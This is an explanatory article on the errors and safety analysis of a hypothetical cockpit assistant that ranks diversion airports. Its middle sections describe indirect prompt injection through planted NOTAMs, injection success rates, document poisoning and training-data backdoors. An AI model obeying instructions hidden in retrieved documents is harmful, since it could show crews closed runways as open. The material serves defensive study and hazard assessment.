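### From the query to the explanation

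When a crew asks where to divert, the assistant answers in five steps. *LeRAAT* (2025), a prototype cockpit adviser for the X-Plane flight simulator, has a similar layout, with a screen for the pilots, a relay server that assembles the prompt, and a language model that writes the response. The prompt is everything the model receives as input, including the developers' standing instructions, the documents and the question.

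| Step | What happens | Error without an attacker | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A search finds the relevant notices, reports and manual pages | It misses a notice or returns an old edition | Plant a document that the search will return |
| Prompt assembly | Ordinary software joins instructions, documents and flight data | It cuts off the end of a long notice | Get text placed next to the developers' instructions |
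| Extraction | The language model turns text into entries, such as "closed until 0600" | It misreads an abbreviation or invents a missing value | Change an entry through a hidden instruction |
| Ranking | The ranking model scores the airports | It ranks correctly from wrong entries | Benefit from the wrong entries |
| Explanation | The language model writes a few sentences for the crew | It adds a false reason or a wrong calculation | Slant the wording |

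An error in the first three steps, unlike one in the explanation, can change the ranking. Errors in the explanation still matter because a crew short of time may read little else.

Looking up documents before answering is called retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model answer from current documents instead of from what it learned in training. For manuals, the search usually computes a list of numbers for the query (q) and for each page (d), and compares them:

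similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The result is close to 1 if the two texts cover the same subject, and the assistant passes the best few pages to the model. This measure ignores dates. If the airline has lowered its wet-runway crosswind limit from 30 knots to 25, the old and new pages are almost identical. The old page might score 0.92 against the query and the new one 0.91, so the model receives the old limit and repeats it accurately. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) describes retrieval errors as a dominant cause of failure in such systems, and lists checking whether a source is still valid among the hard cases. Developers can avoid this error by using ordinary code to remove expired pages before the search. NOTAMs are simpler to handle because code can use an airport's identifier to fetch all its current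 notices.

### Errors that need no attacker

NOTAMs are short and heavily abbreviated, and they do not follow normal English grammar. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2025) argue that language models therefore need effective prompting to translate them. *NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 10,000 expert-annotated notices and a method for teaching a model to interpret them. The method raised accuracy by 30.4 percentage points, so the model had previously been wrong at least 30 percent of the time. *Knots* (2025) introduces another NOTAM data set. It puts five worked examples in the prompt and adds a later processing step to deal with persistent extraction errors.

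Even a low error rate adds up over a whole briefing. If a model reads 99 percent of notices correctly and a diversion involves 60 of them, the chance that it reads them all correctly is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 percent. Most misreadings would concern something harmless, such as an unlit crane, but one could concern the closure at Alder, which is among the 60.

A language model can also invent a fact, which developers call a hallucination. It writes whatever is likely to come next, so if no document gives the length of Birch's runway, it may still write a plausible number. *Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found hallucination rates of 15 to 25 percent on technical questions, even in models adapted to a field. Newer models may do better. Anthropic reports a marked improvement from its Sonnet 4.6 model to Sonnet 5. Developers can reduce the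 problem by letting the model enter "unknown", and by having ordinary code treat an unknown runway length as unsuitable.

Arithmetic goes wrong for a similar reason, because the model predicts digits as it predicts words. If Cedar is 330 nautical miles away, a flight at 8 miles a minute takes about 41 minutes and leaves 39 of the 80 minutes of fuel. An explanation that gives 49 minutes would look just as convincing. The assistant should therefore calculate the figure in ordinary code and give it to the model to copy.

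Answers can also change with wording that shouldn't matter. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had models act as controllers and gave them the same pilot transmissions under five sets of standing instructions, from almost none to very detailed. The replies varied with the instructions. In one run, the prompt included the model's earlier replies, and the model began answering "Roger", so it failed to end radar service and hand the aircraft over to the next airport.

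Part of the variation is deliberate randomness. The model divides its raw score for each possible next word by a setting T, called the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities with the formula used for the ranking model's confidence. It then picks a word at random according to these probabilities. If "closed" scores one point more than "open" and no other word is likely, the model writes "open" 27 percent of the time at T = 1, 12 percent at T = 0.5, and almost never as T approaches zero. A cockpit assistant should run at a temperature near zero. This makes repeated answers to the same prompt more consistent, but rewording the prompt can still change the answer.

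### What aviation evaluations have measured

In *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how an aircraft will move. They recorded small aircraft flying circuits around an airfield and divided the flights into 708 segments covering nine phases, such as the climb and the final approach. Each of 41 models received past readings and predicted the next position and attitude. The best, Qwen3-32B, had an average error of 9.54. In a second comparison, a specialised forecasting program had an error of 7.01, while the language models ranged from 11.28 to 13.59. All the programs did fairly well in cruise and descent, but in climb and approach the language models' errors rose above 13 while the specialised program's stayed below 8.

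PilotBench reports these errors without a unit, so they are useful only for comparison. Its overall score calls for more caution, because Qwen3-32B scores 90.23 in one comparison and 69.21 in another, and the paper does not explain the gap. Most of the models also date from 2024 and 2025. PilotBench does not test advice, but its results support leaving flight times and fuel predictions to specialised software.

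*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the evaluation closest to a cockpit emergency. It uses a simulated cockpit for two light aircraft, in which a model reads instruments and sets switches while an imaginary pilot flies. Twelve models attempted 73 emergency tasks three times each. A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal in the aircraft's handbook and broke no safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4 percent of tasks. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 38 percent (0.726³), so the model handles some tasks dependably and others poorly.

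In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs across the twelve models, the model achieved the critical result, such as restarting the engine, but left other required items undone. Yuan and colleagues also studied 557 failures by four models that show their reasoning. The most common pattern, found in 54 percent, was inconsistency, which usually meant that the model skipped a step it had completed in another run. In 39 percent, the model gave a reason that conflicted with the handbook. One model left the standby battery off after an electrical fire because the fire procedure had included switching it off, although the handbook called for restoring it. Several models gave the same mistaken reasons in certain scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 percent of runs on tasks from those scenarios and 80 percent on a comparison group.

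The models had no handbook text to consult, so these figures show what could happen if an assistant's retrieval fails and it relies on general knowledge. It may give advice that suits most aircraft but not the one in question, and support it with a sensible-sounding reason. The figures do not predict how an assistant with good retrieval would perform.

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about regulations and ground procedures. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 82.7 percent right. Aviation professionals at a conference scored about 95 percent, but few took part and they answered only some of the questions. The models did worst on US regulations, where they got an average of 53 percent wrong, though some of the official answers were mistaken. Brooker and Hughes corrected two of them after noticing that nearly all the models agreed on a different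 answer.

A simpler task produced better results. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to label 94 invented radio exchanges, each with a weather report, as normal or dangerous. The models typically scored above 0.85 on a scale where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. Pilots had checked that each exchange clearly fit one label, which real exchanges often don't.

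### Hidden instructions

In prompt injection, someone places text in the model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is direct if the user enters the text, and indirect if the text is in a document that the assistant retrieves. A crew can therefore trigger an indirect injection by asking an ordinary question. For instance, a notice about Alder could end with a sentence telling any language model to report every runway there as open.

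A model is vulnerable to this because its instructions and its data arrive by the same route. As *SoK* (2024) explains, the application combines the developers' instructions with outside input and processes them as a single command. The model then computes

P(next word | instructions, documents, text so far)

and every word before the bar can influence the result. Developers can insert markers between the parts and train the model to give more weight to its instructions, but the model learns this as a tendency. It has no separate input that accepts only instructions.

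Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent defence because they need to interpret the data to use it. An assistant processes a planted sentence the same way it processes "closed until 0600".

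A forged notice can do harm without a hidden instruction. If it states that Birch is closed, the assistant will drop Birch from the list, as would a pilot who read the notice. An injected instruction can do wider harm, because a sentence in a notice about Alder could affect how the model treats Birch's weather report. The crew may also never see the instruction, since they use the assistant to avoid reading 60 notices.

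### Which texts an outsider could influence

The table rates how hard it would be for an outsider to insert their own wording into each kind of text. The ratings are estimates based on who can write to each source.

| Text | Who writes it | Difficulty for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Shared documents, such as a handling company's airport briefing | Staff at several companies | Low to moderate: one stolen password may be enough |
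| Pilot reports of weather | Any pilot, usually through a controller who types a summary | Low for a false report, high for exact wording |
| Datalink messages | Controllers and airline staff | Moderate: needs a radio, special software and an aircraft in range |
| NOTAMs | Authorised staff, through a national office | High, but lower for an insider |
| Company manuals | The airline's own editors | High, but lower for an insider |

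Researchers have demonstrated the datalink route with conventional equipment and no language model. Controller–Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) carries clearances and free text to the cockpit without encryption. For *Sliding into the Flight Deck's DMs*, Ziazi, Aleem and colleagues (2026) built a false ground station and used it to send fake flight instructions to certifiable avionics in a test set-up. Earlier conference slides by Sathaye, who also worked on that study, conclude that a datalink attack alone is less likely to cause harm because aviation has other safeguards, but that the threat grows if the attacker also targets other systems.

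There appears to be no documented case of prompt injection against an aviation assistant, either in service or in a published test. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because hardly any assistants in service read text from outside the airline.

### How often injections succeed

The figures below come from general-purpose tests, none of which used NOTAMs. Anthropic published most of the figures in system cards (its reports on new models), and several come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and the rival models. VentureBeat reports the results for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports those for Opus 4.5, the oldest model.

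| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code, no extra safeguards | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
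| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan, indirect injection | Not quoted | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | Not quoted | 20.0% within 15 |

Resistance to attack depends on the setting as well as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while writing code but not while operating a computer through its screen, where extra safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts only to 57.1 percent. Newer models do not always score better. VentureBeat reports that in another coding test, an attacker who adapted to the model's responses succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts, or 2.09 percent with safeguards. The tests may have changed between the two system cards.

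If attempts were independent, an attack with success rate p would succeed at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 4.5, this predicts a 99 percent attack success rate within 100 attempts, well above the measured 63 percent. Attacks therefore fail repeatedly in some test situations and succeed quickly in others. Developers can't use the single-attempt figure to calculate the risk from repeated attempts, so they need to measure both.

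The repeated-attempt figure is more relevant to a cockpit assistant, even if an attacker can plant only one notice. Someone with access to the same language model can test hundreds of wordings on the ground and plant one that works. That notice could then mislead the assistant on every aircraft that uses the same frozen model.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 withstood attacks in all 129 browser test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. According to the same article, OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists attack success rates on another test, LivePI, from 10.7 percent for Opus 4.6 to 29.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but doesn't give the number of attempts.

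### Poisoned documents and training data

Someone who poisons a document store adds or alters a document that the assistant will later retrieve. The document may contain a hidden instruction or just a false fact, such as a crosswind limit of 40 knots. A large store gives little protection because only the best few matches reach the model. One page among 20,000 can be enough if it closely resembles the likely query. Unlike a NOTAM, which expires, the page affects every later query on the subject until someone removes it.

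An airline can limit the store to documents that its own staff have approved, and record a hash of each one. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Checking the hash confirms that a document is the one the airline approved, but not that its contents are correct. Iyengar and colleagues warn that retrieved text may be unverified and that its errors may carry over into the answer.

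Poisoned training data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to create one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly changed, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. But the backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and it is unclear whether so few documents could teach a larger model something subtler, such as reporting closed runways as open.

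Finding a backdoor afterwards is difficult. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes attempts to recover the triggers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model with full access to its weights. Searches found other phrases that set off the hidden behaviour about 99 percent of the time, but recovered only about 17 percent of the true triggers, against a baseline of 14 percent. Removing the phrases found would therefore leave most of the true triggers in place. Maloyan concludes that controlling the training data should come first, which is hard for an airline that buys a general-purpose model and can't see the data it was trained on.

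### Comparing the defences

A road-traffic study, *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026), offers a rough comparison of defences against injection. It simulated a language model that handles roadside advisories and operators' messages. Direct attacks succeeded every time against the unprotected model and 96.2 percent of the time when the model was instructed to refuse unsafe requests. A filter combined with a fixed output format lowered the rate to 60.3 percent. The complete system, which had five layers of protection, let through none of 500 attacks.

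That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the 500 attacks were of a different kind. One passage in the paper reports that they succeeded against unprotected models only 3 times in 500, and the difference between that and zero could easily be chance, but another passage implies a success rate above 30 percent. The study's most useful finding for aviation is that instructions alone achieved very little.

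The best models had low rates in the Gray Swan test because they were trained to resist prompt attacks, which costs the airline nothing extra. However, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) argues that trained defences respond to superficial features of the text. NOTAMs contain many genuine commands, such as an order to contact the tower before taxiing, and a model that has learned to ignore commands in documents might ignore these too.

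Filters have a similar weakness. The filter in the road-traffic study missed 2.0 percent of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.7 percent of harmless messages. If a filter had the same error rates on NOTAMs and its errors were independent, it would block at least one genuine notice in 81 percent of diversions with 60 notices. The blocked notice could be the one reporting that Alder's runway is closed, so the screen should show the crew blocked notices in their original wording.

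Developers can also have several models read the same text and take a majority vote. If an attack fools each of three models 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, it fools the majority 10.4 percent of the time. In Maloyan's experiments, a committee of seven models cut the attack success rate against one small model from 73.8 to 19.3 percent. But attacks on one open model worked on another up to 62.6 percent of the time, so the errors are far from independent. Running seven models also takes about seven times the computing.

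Separating trusted from untrusted text limits what a successful attack can affect. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions two methods from Microsoft: "spotlighting", which sets untrusted text apart in the prompt, and FIDES, which tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to block injected commands. The diversion assistant could apply the idea by processing each notice in a separate prompt. A hidden instruction in a notice about Alder could then corrupt Alder's entry, but that prompt would not contain Birch's weather report. Separate prompts take more computing than one long prompt, and the model might miss a link between two notices, such as when one cancels the other.

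The separation works only if the entries cannot pass the instruction on. The language model should therefore fill in fixed fields, such as a runway number, a time and a status of "open", "closed" or "unknown", and then write the explanation from these fields without seeing the original notices again. The fields can still contain wrong information. In PilotBench, one model produced perfectly formatted answers in which only 0.7 percent of the fields held valid values. An attacker could also mislead the pilot within the fixed format by getting the model to enter "open" for a closed runway.

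Limiting the model's access to other software reduces the harm further. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and external content than directly in a chat. In Maloyan's tests of models that operate other programs, defences that included a fixed list of permitted actions cut the attacks' average success rate from 53.7 to 12.4 percent. The diversion assistant only needs to read data and fill a screen. If it can't send messages or load a route, a hidden instruction can still cause it to show the crew misleading information, but the crew would have to act on it.

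Citing sources helps against both attacks and ordinary errors. The assistant can attach to each entry the exact words it came from, and ordinary code can check that those words appear in the notice, to catch invented sources. A misreading passes that check, but the crew can notice it if, for example, the screen shows Alder's long runway as open next to a quotation saying it is closed until six. Quotations don't reveal notices that the search missed, but the code can detect these by comparing the number of notices the model processed for each airport with the number the NOTAM service issued.

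## Failure modes, hazard classification and fault trees

An outdated notice, a spoofed position and an unfamiliar mix of snow and low fuel can each lead the diversion assistant to recommend the wrong airport. Its developers need to know how much harm each problem could do, and what else would have to go wrong for anyone to be hurt. Aviation engineers work this out with three analyses, all much older than today's learned models.

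### What the three analyses produce

ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and its companion standard, ARP4761A, covers methods for assessing their safety. EASA says applicants may adapt ARP4754B and ARP4761 when they set the assurance level of an aircraft system with a machine-learning component.

| Analysis | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard assessment | The system's functions, whatever parts will perform them | A list of failure conditions, each with a severity class, which sets the assurance level and any probability target |
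| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | The parts of the design | The ways each part can fail, with their effects and means of detection |
| Fault tree analysis | One unwanted event, usually a failure condition | The combinations of failures that are enough to cause it |

The hazard assessment comes first because it needs no design. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers must define the main functions and then the sub-functions before they think about architecture, and they update the hazard assessment later. Once they have a proposed design, they can draw a first fault tree to check whether the design could meet the targets. The failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) then supplies the tree with causes and, for hardware, failure rates.

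### Severity of the assistant's failures

The diversion assistant's main function is to rank the airports where the aircraft could land. Analysts can borrow from HAZOP, a technique from the chemical industry, to find out how this could go wrong. A team applies guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to each intended behaviour. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses HAZOP on systems with learned components. For the assistant, "no" suggests missing advice and "too much" overconfident advice. Adding "wrong", "late" and "old" to these two gives five kinds of failure.

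The severity of each depends on how much fuel is left and on whether the crew notice the error before they commit to an airport. With 80 minutes of fuel, they can usually fly to an airport, find it unusable and still reach another. With 45 minutes, they have only 15 above the 30-minute reserve, so they probably can't divert a second time. The classes below are illustrative, and an applicant would have to agree the actual classes with the authority.

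| Advice | Example | 80 min, noticed | 80 min, unnoticed | 45 min, noticed | 45 min, unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The screen stays blank, or the list omits a good airport | Minor | Minor | Major | Major |
| False | Alder ranks first although its long runway is closed | Minor | Major | Major | Hazardous |
| Late | The ranking takes three minutes | Minor | Minor | Major | Major |
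| Outdated | The ranking uses notices from before the runway closed | Minor | Major | Major | Hazardous |
| Overconfident | Birch seems sure to stay within the crosswind limit, but gusts are likely | Minor | Major | Minor | Hazardous |

In the worst case of false advice, the crew reach Alder with little more than their reserve fuel and have to use the short runway. The aircraft could run off the end and seriously injure a few people, so the failure is classified as hazardous. An analyst who assumed that both of Alder's runways were closed could argue for classifying it as catastrophic.

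Noticing that advice is late does not help, because the aircraft has already burned the fuel. If an airport lies behind the aircraft, a three-minute wait uses six minutes of fuel, because the aircraft flies away from the airport and then back. A crew flying at 480 knots with 15 minutes of spare fuel can then reach such an airport only if it was within 72 nautical miles when they asked, instead of 120.

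A single hazardous entry requires level B, so this version of the assistant would exceed EASA's current limit for learned parts. The developers could raise the minimum fuel in the operational domain from 40 minutes to 60, but crews with the least fuel would then get no ranking. They could instead add a separate checker. ARP4754B allows a lower level for a part if an independent part would also have to fail for the hazard to occur, but EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside the AI constituent. The checker would therefore have to be outside the AI constituent and independent of the models.

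In a published assessment of Daedalean's camera system for detecting other aircraft, Cima and colleagues class a failure as minor if the system stops working and warns the pilot, major if it stops without a warning, and hazardous if there is no warning and another aircraft is a threat. Misleading guidance gets the same three classes. They also list a failure in which the system keeps running below 300 feet, where it should switch off because false alerts about traffic on the ground could distract the crew during landing. An assistant that displayed a new ranking just before touchdown would cause a similar problem.

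These classes depend on the assumption that pilots keep looking out for traffic as carefully as they did without the system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) also relies on the crew in its example of a camera system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The paper classes both loss and malfunction of the alert as minor because pilots look for the signs themselves. That argument would be hard to make for the diversion assistant, because crews use it partly to avoid reading 60 notices and so may not have the information to spot its mistakes.

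Road-vehicle engineers follow a stricter rule. The standard ISO 26262, quoted in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), requires analysts to ignore safety mechanisms when they first assess a hazard. Under a similar rule, the diversion assistant's developers would not be able to justify a lower hazard class by adding a checker that warns the crew.

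### The failure mode table

In an FMEA, engineers start with the parts of a system, list how each could fail, and trace the effects upwards through the system. A version called FMECA adds a rating of how critical each failure is. The table covers eight failure modes of the diversion assistant.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model enters a closed runway as open | Shift: a NOTAM office changes its wording | Alder ranks first | The crew compare the entry with the quoted notice | Let the model enter "unknown", and treat that as closed |
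| The ranking model favours an airport with too little fire cover | Shift: few night flights in training, and no requirement on fire cover | Birch ranks first at night | None on board; pilots may notice in a later review | Add the requirement and remove such airports with ordinary code |
| The displayed confidence is too high | Shift: the flight combines conditions that were rare in training | The crew skip their own checks | Compare confidence with results over many flights | Recalibrate, and hide the figure on unfamiliar flights |
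| The aircraft's position is wrong by 40 miles | Attack: spoofing | An airport beyond safe reach seems close enough | Compare satellite and inertial positions | Withdraw the ranking |
| The language model follows an instruction hidden in a notice | Attack: prompt injection | A closed runway counts as open | The crew compare the entry with the quoted notice | Use a separate prompt and fixed fields for each notice |
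| The NOTAM database is out of date | Software fault: an update fails without an alarm | A new closure is missing | Check the time of the last successful update | Withdraw the ranking if the data are too old |
| Runway lengths in feet count as metres | Software fault: the code lacks a conversion | Short runways seem long enough | Test the code on airports with known runways | Store the unit with every length |
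| The ranking arrives late | Software fault: another program occupies the processor | The aircraft flies farther from Birch | A timer | After ten seconds, list the open runways without a ranking |

The table shows which failure modes each protection misses. For example, quoting the notice beside its entry does not protect against an outdated database, because the notice that would expose the error is missing from it.

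The table can also show where detection is weak. Suppose engineers relied on a range check to catch feet mistaken for metres. The check would catch a 10,000-foot runway, which would appear to be 10,000 metres long. It might miss a 5,000-foot (1,524-metre) runway, which would appear to be 5,000 metres long, because a very small number of runways are that long.

An FMEA usually treats each failure on its own, so engineers need a different method to find combinations of failures. If the language model misreads the closure at Alder, for example, the effect depends on whether the checker is working.

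### A fault tree for a bad diversion

A fault tree starts with an unwanted "top event" and works down to its causes. Engineers join the causes with gates. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Suppose the developers have added a checker, an ordinary program that tests the first-ranked airport before it appears on the screen. It compares the distance with the fuel and the runways with the company's limits. It finds closures by reading the standard code that accompanies the text of NOTAMs, so it doesn't repeat the language model's misreadings.

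The top event is "crew diverts to an unsuitable airport on the assistant's advice". It needs three things to happen together, so they meet at an AND gate:

- The ranking model puts an unsuitable airport first.
- The checker passes that airport.
- The crew accept it without finding the error.

OR gates connect the ranking and the checker to the basic events in the table. The crew's acceptance is itself a basic event, C.

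| Basic event | Makes the ranking wrong | Defeats the checker |
|---|---|---|
| M: the language model misreads a closure | Yes | No |
| R: the ranking model chooses badly from correct entries | Yes | No |
| K: the checker has a software fault | No | Yes |
| D: the NOTAM database lacks a recent closure | Yes | Yes |
| P: the aircraft's position is false | Yes | Yes |
| F: nobody specified the limit that the airport breaks | Yes | Yes |

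With + for "or" and · for "and", the tree is

top event = (M + R + D + P + F) · (K + D + P + F) · C

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. The combination M, D and C is a cut set, for example, but not a minimal one, because D and C are enough without M. Removing such extras leaves five minimal cut sets:

- D and C: the database lacks the closure, and the crew accept the advice.
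- P and C: the position is false, and the crew accept the advice.
- F and C: nobody specified the limit, and the crew accept the advice.
- M, K and C: the language model misreads a closure, the checker is faulty, and the crew accept the advice.
- R, K and C: the ranking model chooses badly, the checker is faulty, and the crew accept the advice.

The checker therefore protects well against model errors, which reach the crew only if another fault also occurs, but it provides no protection in the three shorter cut sets.

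### One database behind two checks

Suppose Alder closes its long runway at 14:00, but the assistant's NOTAM database last updated at 12:00. The language model reads every notice in the database correctly. The ranking model puts Alder first because it is the nearest airport and seems to have a long open runway. The checker finds no closure code and approves the choice. Every part works as designed, and the agreement between the models and the checker makes the advice look more reliable than it is.

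When a model and its checker rely on the same database, old data can make both fail at once. Engineers call this a common cause. A fault tree can hide it if they draw "the model has old data" and "the checker has old data" as separate events. If the database lacks a relevant closure in 1 of 1,000 diversions, multiplying the two probabilities would suggest that bad advice gets through once in a million diversions. The true figure is once in 1,000, before counting the chance that the crew catches the error.

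The crew's check may not be independent either. If they check Alder on a tablet that uses the same database, they also see the runway listed as open. D then becomes a minimal cut set by itself, because one failed update defeats the models, the checker and the crew. Calling a controller who knows the runway's current state would give the crew an independent check.

The developers could give the checker its own copy of the notices from another supplier. One outdated copy would then no longer cause both the assistant and the checker to fail. But both suppliers may get their notices from the same national office, and if that office publishes the closure late, both copies will lack it. Counting the notices would not reveal the missing one either if the expected number came from the same outdated database.

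Conventional safety assessments use common mode analysis to look for shared weaknesses, including those caused by development errors. When developers duplicate a function to make it more reliable, EASA wants them to take particular care, for example by checking that the two versions have uncorrelated errors. Even two language models from different companies may misread the same abbreviation.

### Where the methods strain

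Engineers developed fault trees mainly for equipment whose parts wear out or break. The 2018 road-vehicle paper describes them as drawn from a detailed design and used chiefly to analyze hardware and calculate fault rates. Records of pumps and valves can show how often each type fails. A neural network has no comparable parts, because its weights do not wear out and changing one weight may affect many answers slightly. Event R in the tree, a bad choice by the ranking model, therefore has no smaller events below it.

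Pai points out that a frozen model's errors are systematic and depend on the input. Event R therefore does not occur at random, as a stuck valve does, and its probability has to be estimated from the mix of flights.

This dependence on input can link events that look independent in the tree. Suppose a tenth of diversions happen in severe storms, and the ranking is wrong in 10 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Crews miss half the errors in storms, when they are busiest, and a tenth of them otherwise. Without the checker, crews would follow wrong advice in 0.59 percent of diversions. An engineer who multiplied the average rates of wrong rankings (1.9 percent) and missed errors (14 percent) would get 0.27 percent, less than half the true figure. A search for shared components would not find this link, because nothing broke in the assistant or the checker.

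The cause column of an FMEA can also stay empty. Cima and colleagues mention a test example in which a network consistently identified traffic cones as helicopters. The developers could name and reproduce the failure without knowing what in the network caused it. Cima and colleagues suggest examining which parts of the picture triggered the detection and finding other pictures that put the network in a similar state. This could help distinguish a systematic error from an isolated one, but it may not reveal a cause that engineers can remove.

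Another weakness is that the tables contain only what someone thought of. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional techniques depend on the team's experience and handle simultaneous risks poorly. It presents a tool that uses a language model to propose scenarios from NASA's collection of voluntary incident reports. An analyst names an outcome, such as a damaged aircraft, and the tool suggests a combination of causes and a story that connects them.

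One version searches for plausible combinations of causes before it prompts the language model to write a story. For each group size (single causes, pairs and so on), it calculates the share of the combination's groups that have preceded the same outcome before, then adds these shares to get a score. If icing and a communication breakdown have each preceded an emergency landing, but never together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2. Each new combination must also differ from past events.

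Giving the language model examples raised the share of valid scenarios by about 52 percent. Mascia and colleagues measured realism by comparing each scenario with the most similar held-back real report. That measure favours scenarios that resemble past incidents, and past reports probably contain few failures of learned assistants. The tool could help analysts find combinations of weather, workload and equipment faults, but there is little reason to expect it to predict a new kind of model error.

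### Failure modes at the output

Engineers disagree about whether a learned model can have failure modes. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a safety mailing list, Pai (2023) described this dispute in the joint committee writing ARP6983, a planned standard for machine learning in aviation. He noted that EASA accepted failure modes and failure rates for learned models, and argued that this contradicted EASA's position that software has neither.

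Under EASA's expected means of compliance MOC SA-01-6, applicants establish a taxonomy of the AI constituent's failures, then evaluate the possible failure modes and how to detect them. Neither step requires them to find a cause within the network's weights. The taxonomy could start with missed signs and false detections for a system that detects runway signs, and with the five kinds of bad advice for the diversion assistant.

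This is a good answer to the objection that networks have no parts. The crew receive the same bad ranking whether it comes from one weight or a million, and a checker can test the ranking without knowing which. The list is also easier to complete, because there are far fewer ways for a ranking to be wrong than there are causes of a wrong ranking. Pai's charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. But developers of a learned model expect it to make some errors and can measure how often, whereas developers of conventional software aim to remove every error they find. Leaving the model's known errors out of the fault tree for the sake of consistency would make the tree less accurate.

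EASA also partly addresses the dependence on input. In its worked procedure, developers look for regions of the design domain where the model's errors are unusually large, then add protections or limits there. The diversion assistant's developers could replace event R with separate events for bad choices at night, in snow and in ordinary conditions. Each event would have its own likelihood, and the crew's chance of noticing the bad choice could differ too. This works only for conditions the developers have identified and tested. EASA acknowledges that connecting the probabilities used in machine learning with safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

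Defining failure modes at the output works less well for free text. A ranking of three airports can be missing, late or wrong in a limited number of ways, but an explanation can mislead in too many ways to list. Developers can treat any misleading explanation as a single failure mode and assume its worst credible effect. They would then have to give a harmless slip the same classification as a false statement about fuel, unless they restrict the explanation to facts that ordinary code can check.

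The draft European rule NPA 2025-07 would require a risk assessment covering both traditional failure modes and hazards specific to AI, according to regulatory specialists at the training company CAE, writing in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

### Published analyses of learned systems

The most detailed public examples concern camera systems.

| System | What it gives the pilot | Most severe class | Fault tree |
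|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detection (Cima and colleagues) | Alerts about nearby aircraft | Hazardous | Removed from the public report |
| Landing guidance (EASA) | The aircraft's position relative to the runway | Hazardous | Not in EASA's summary |
| No-entry sign alert (Pai) | A warning while taxiing | Minor | Summarised from an earlier study |

The landing system only displays information, which puts it at Level 1A, but it can still contribute to hazardous failures. On a large aeroplane, a hazardous classification would normally put the system beyond EASA's present limit, though the scales for small aircraft like those in the example are less demanding. EASA expects failures to be classed as more severe if the system connects to an autopilot. The traffic system's failures also become more severe in its version for aircraft without a pilot, where an unannounced loss of alerts during a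 threat is catastrophic.

The public report on the traffic system omits the fault tree and assurance levels for reasons of confidentiality, so outsiders can check the hazard classes but not the reasoning that connects the network's errors to them. According to the report, a fault tree must account for how the network interacts with the tracking software that combines its detections over time. Missing an aircraft in one image may not matter if the tracking software can fill the gap, but missing it in several consecutive images could make it disappear from the display.

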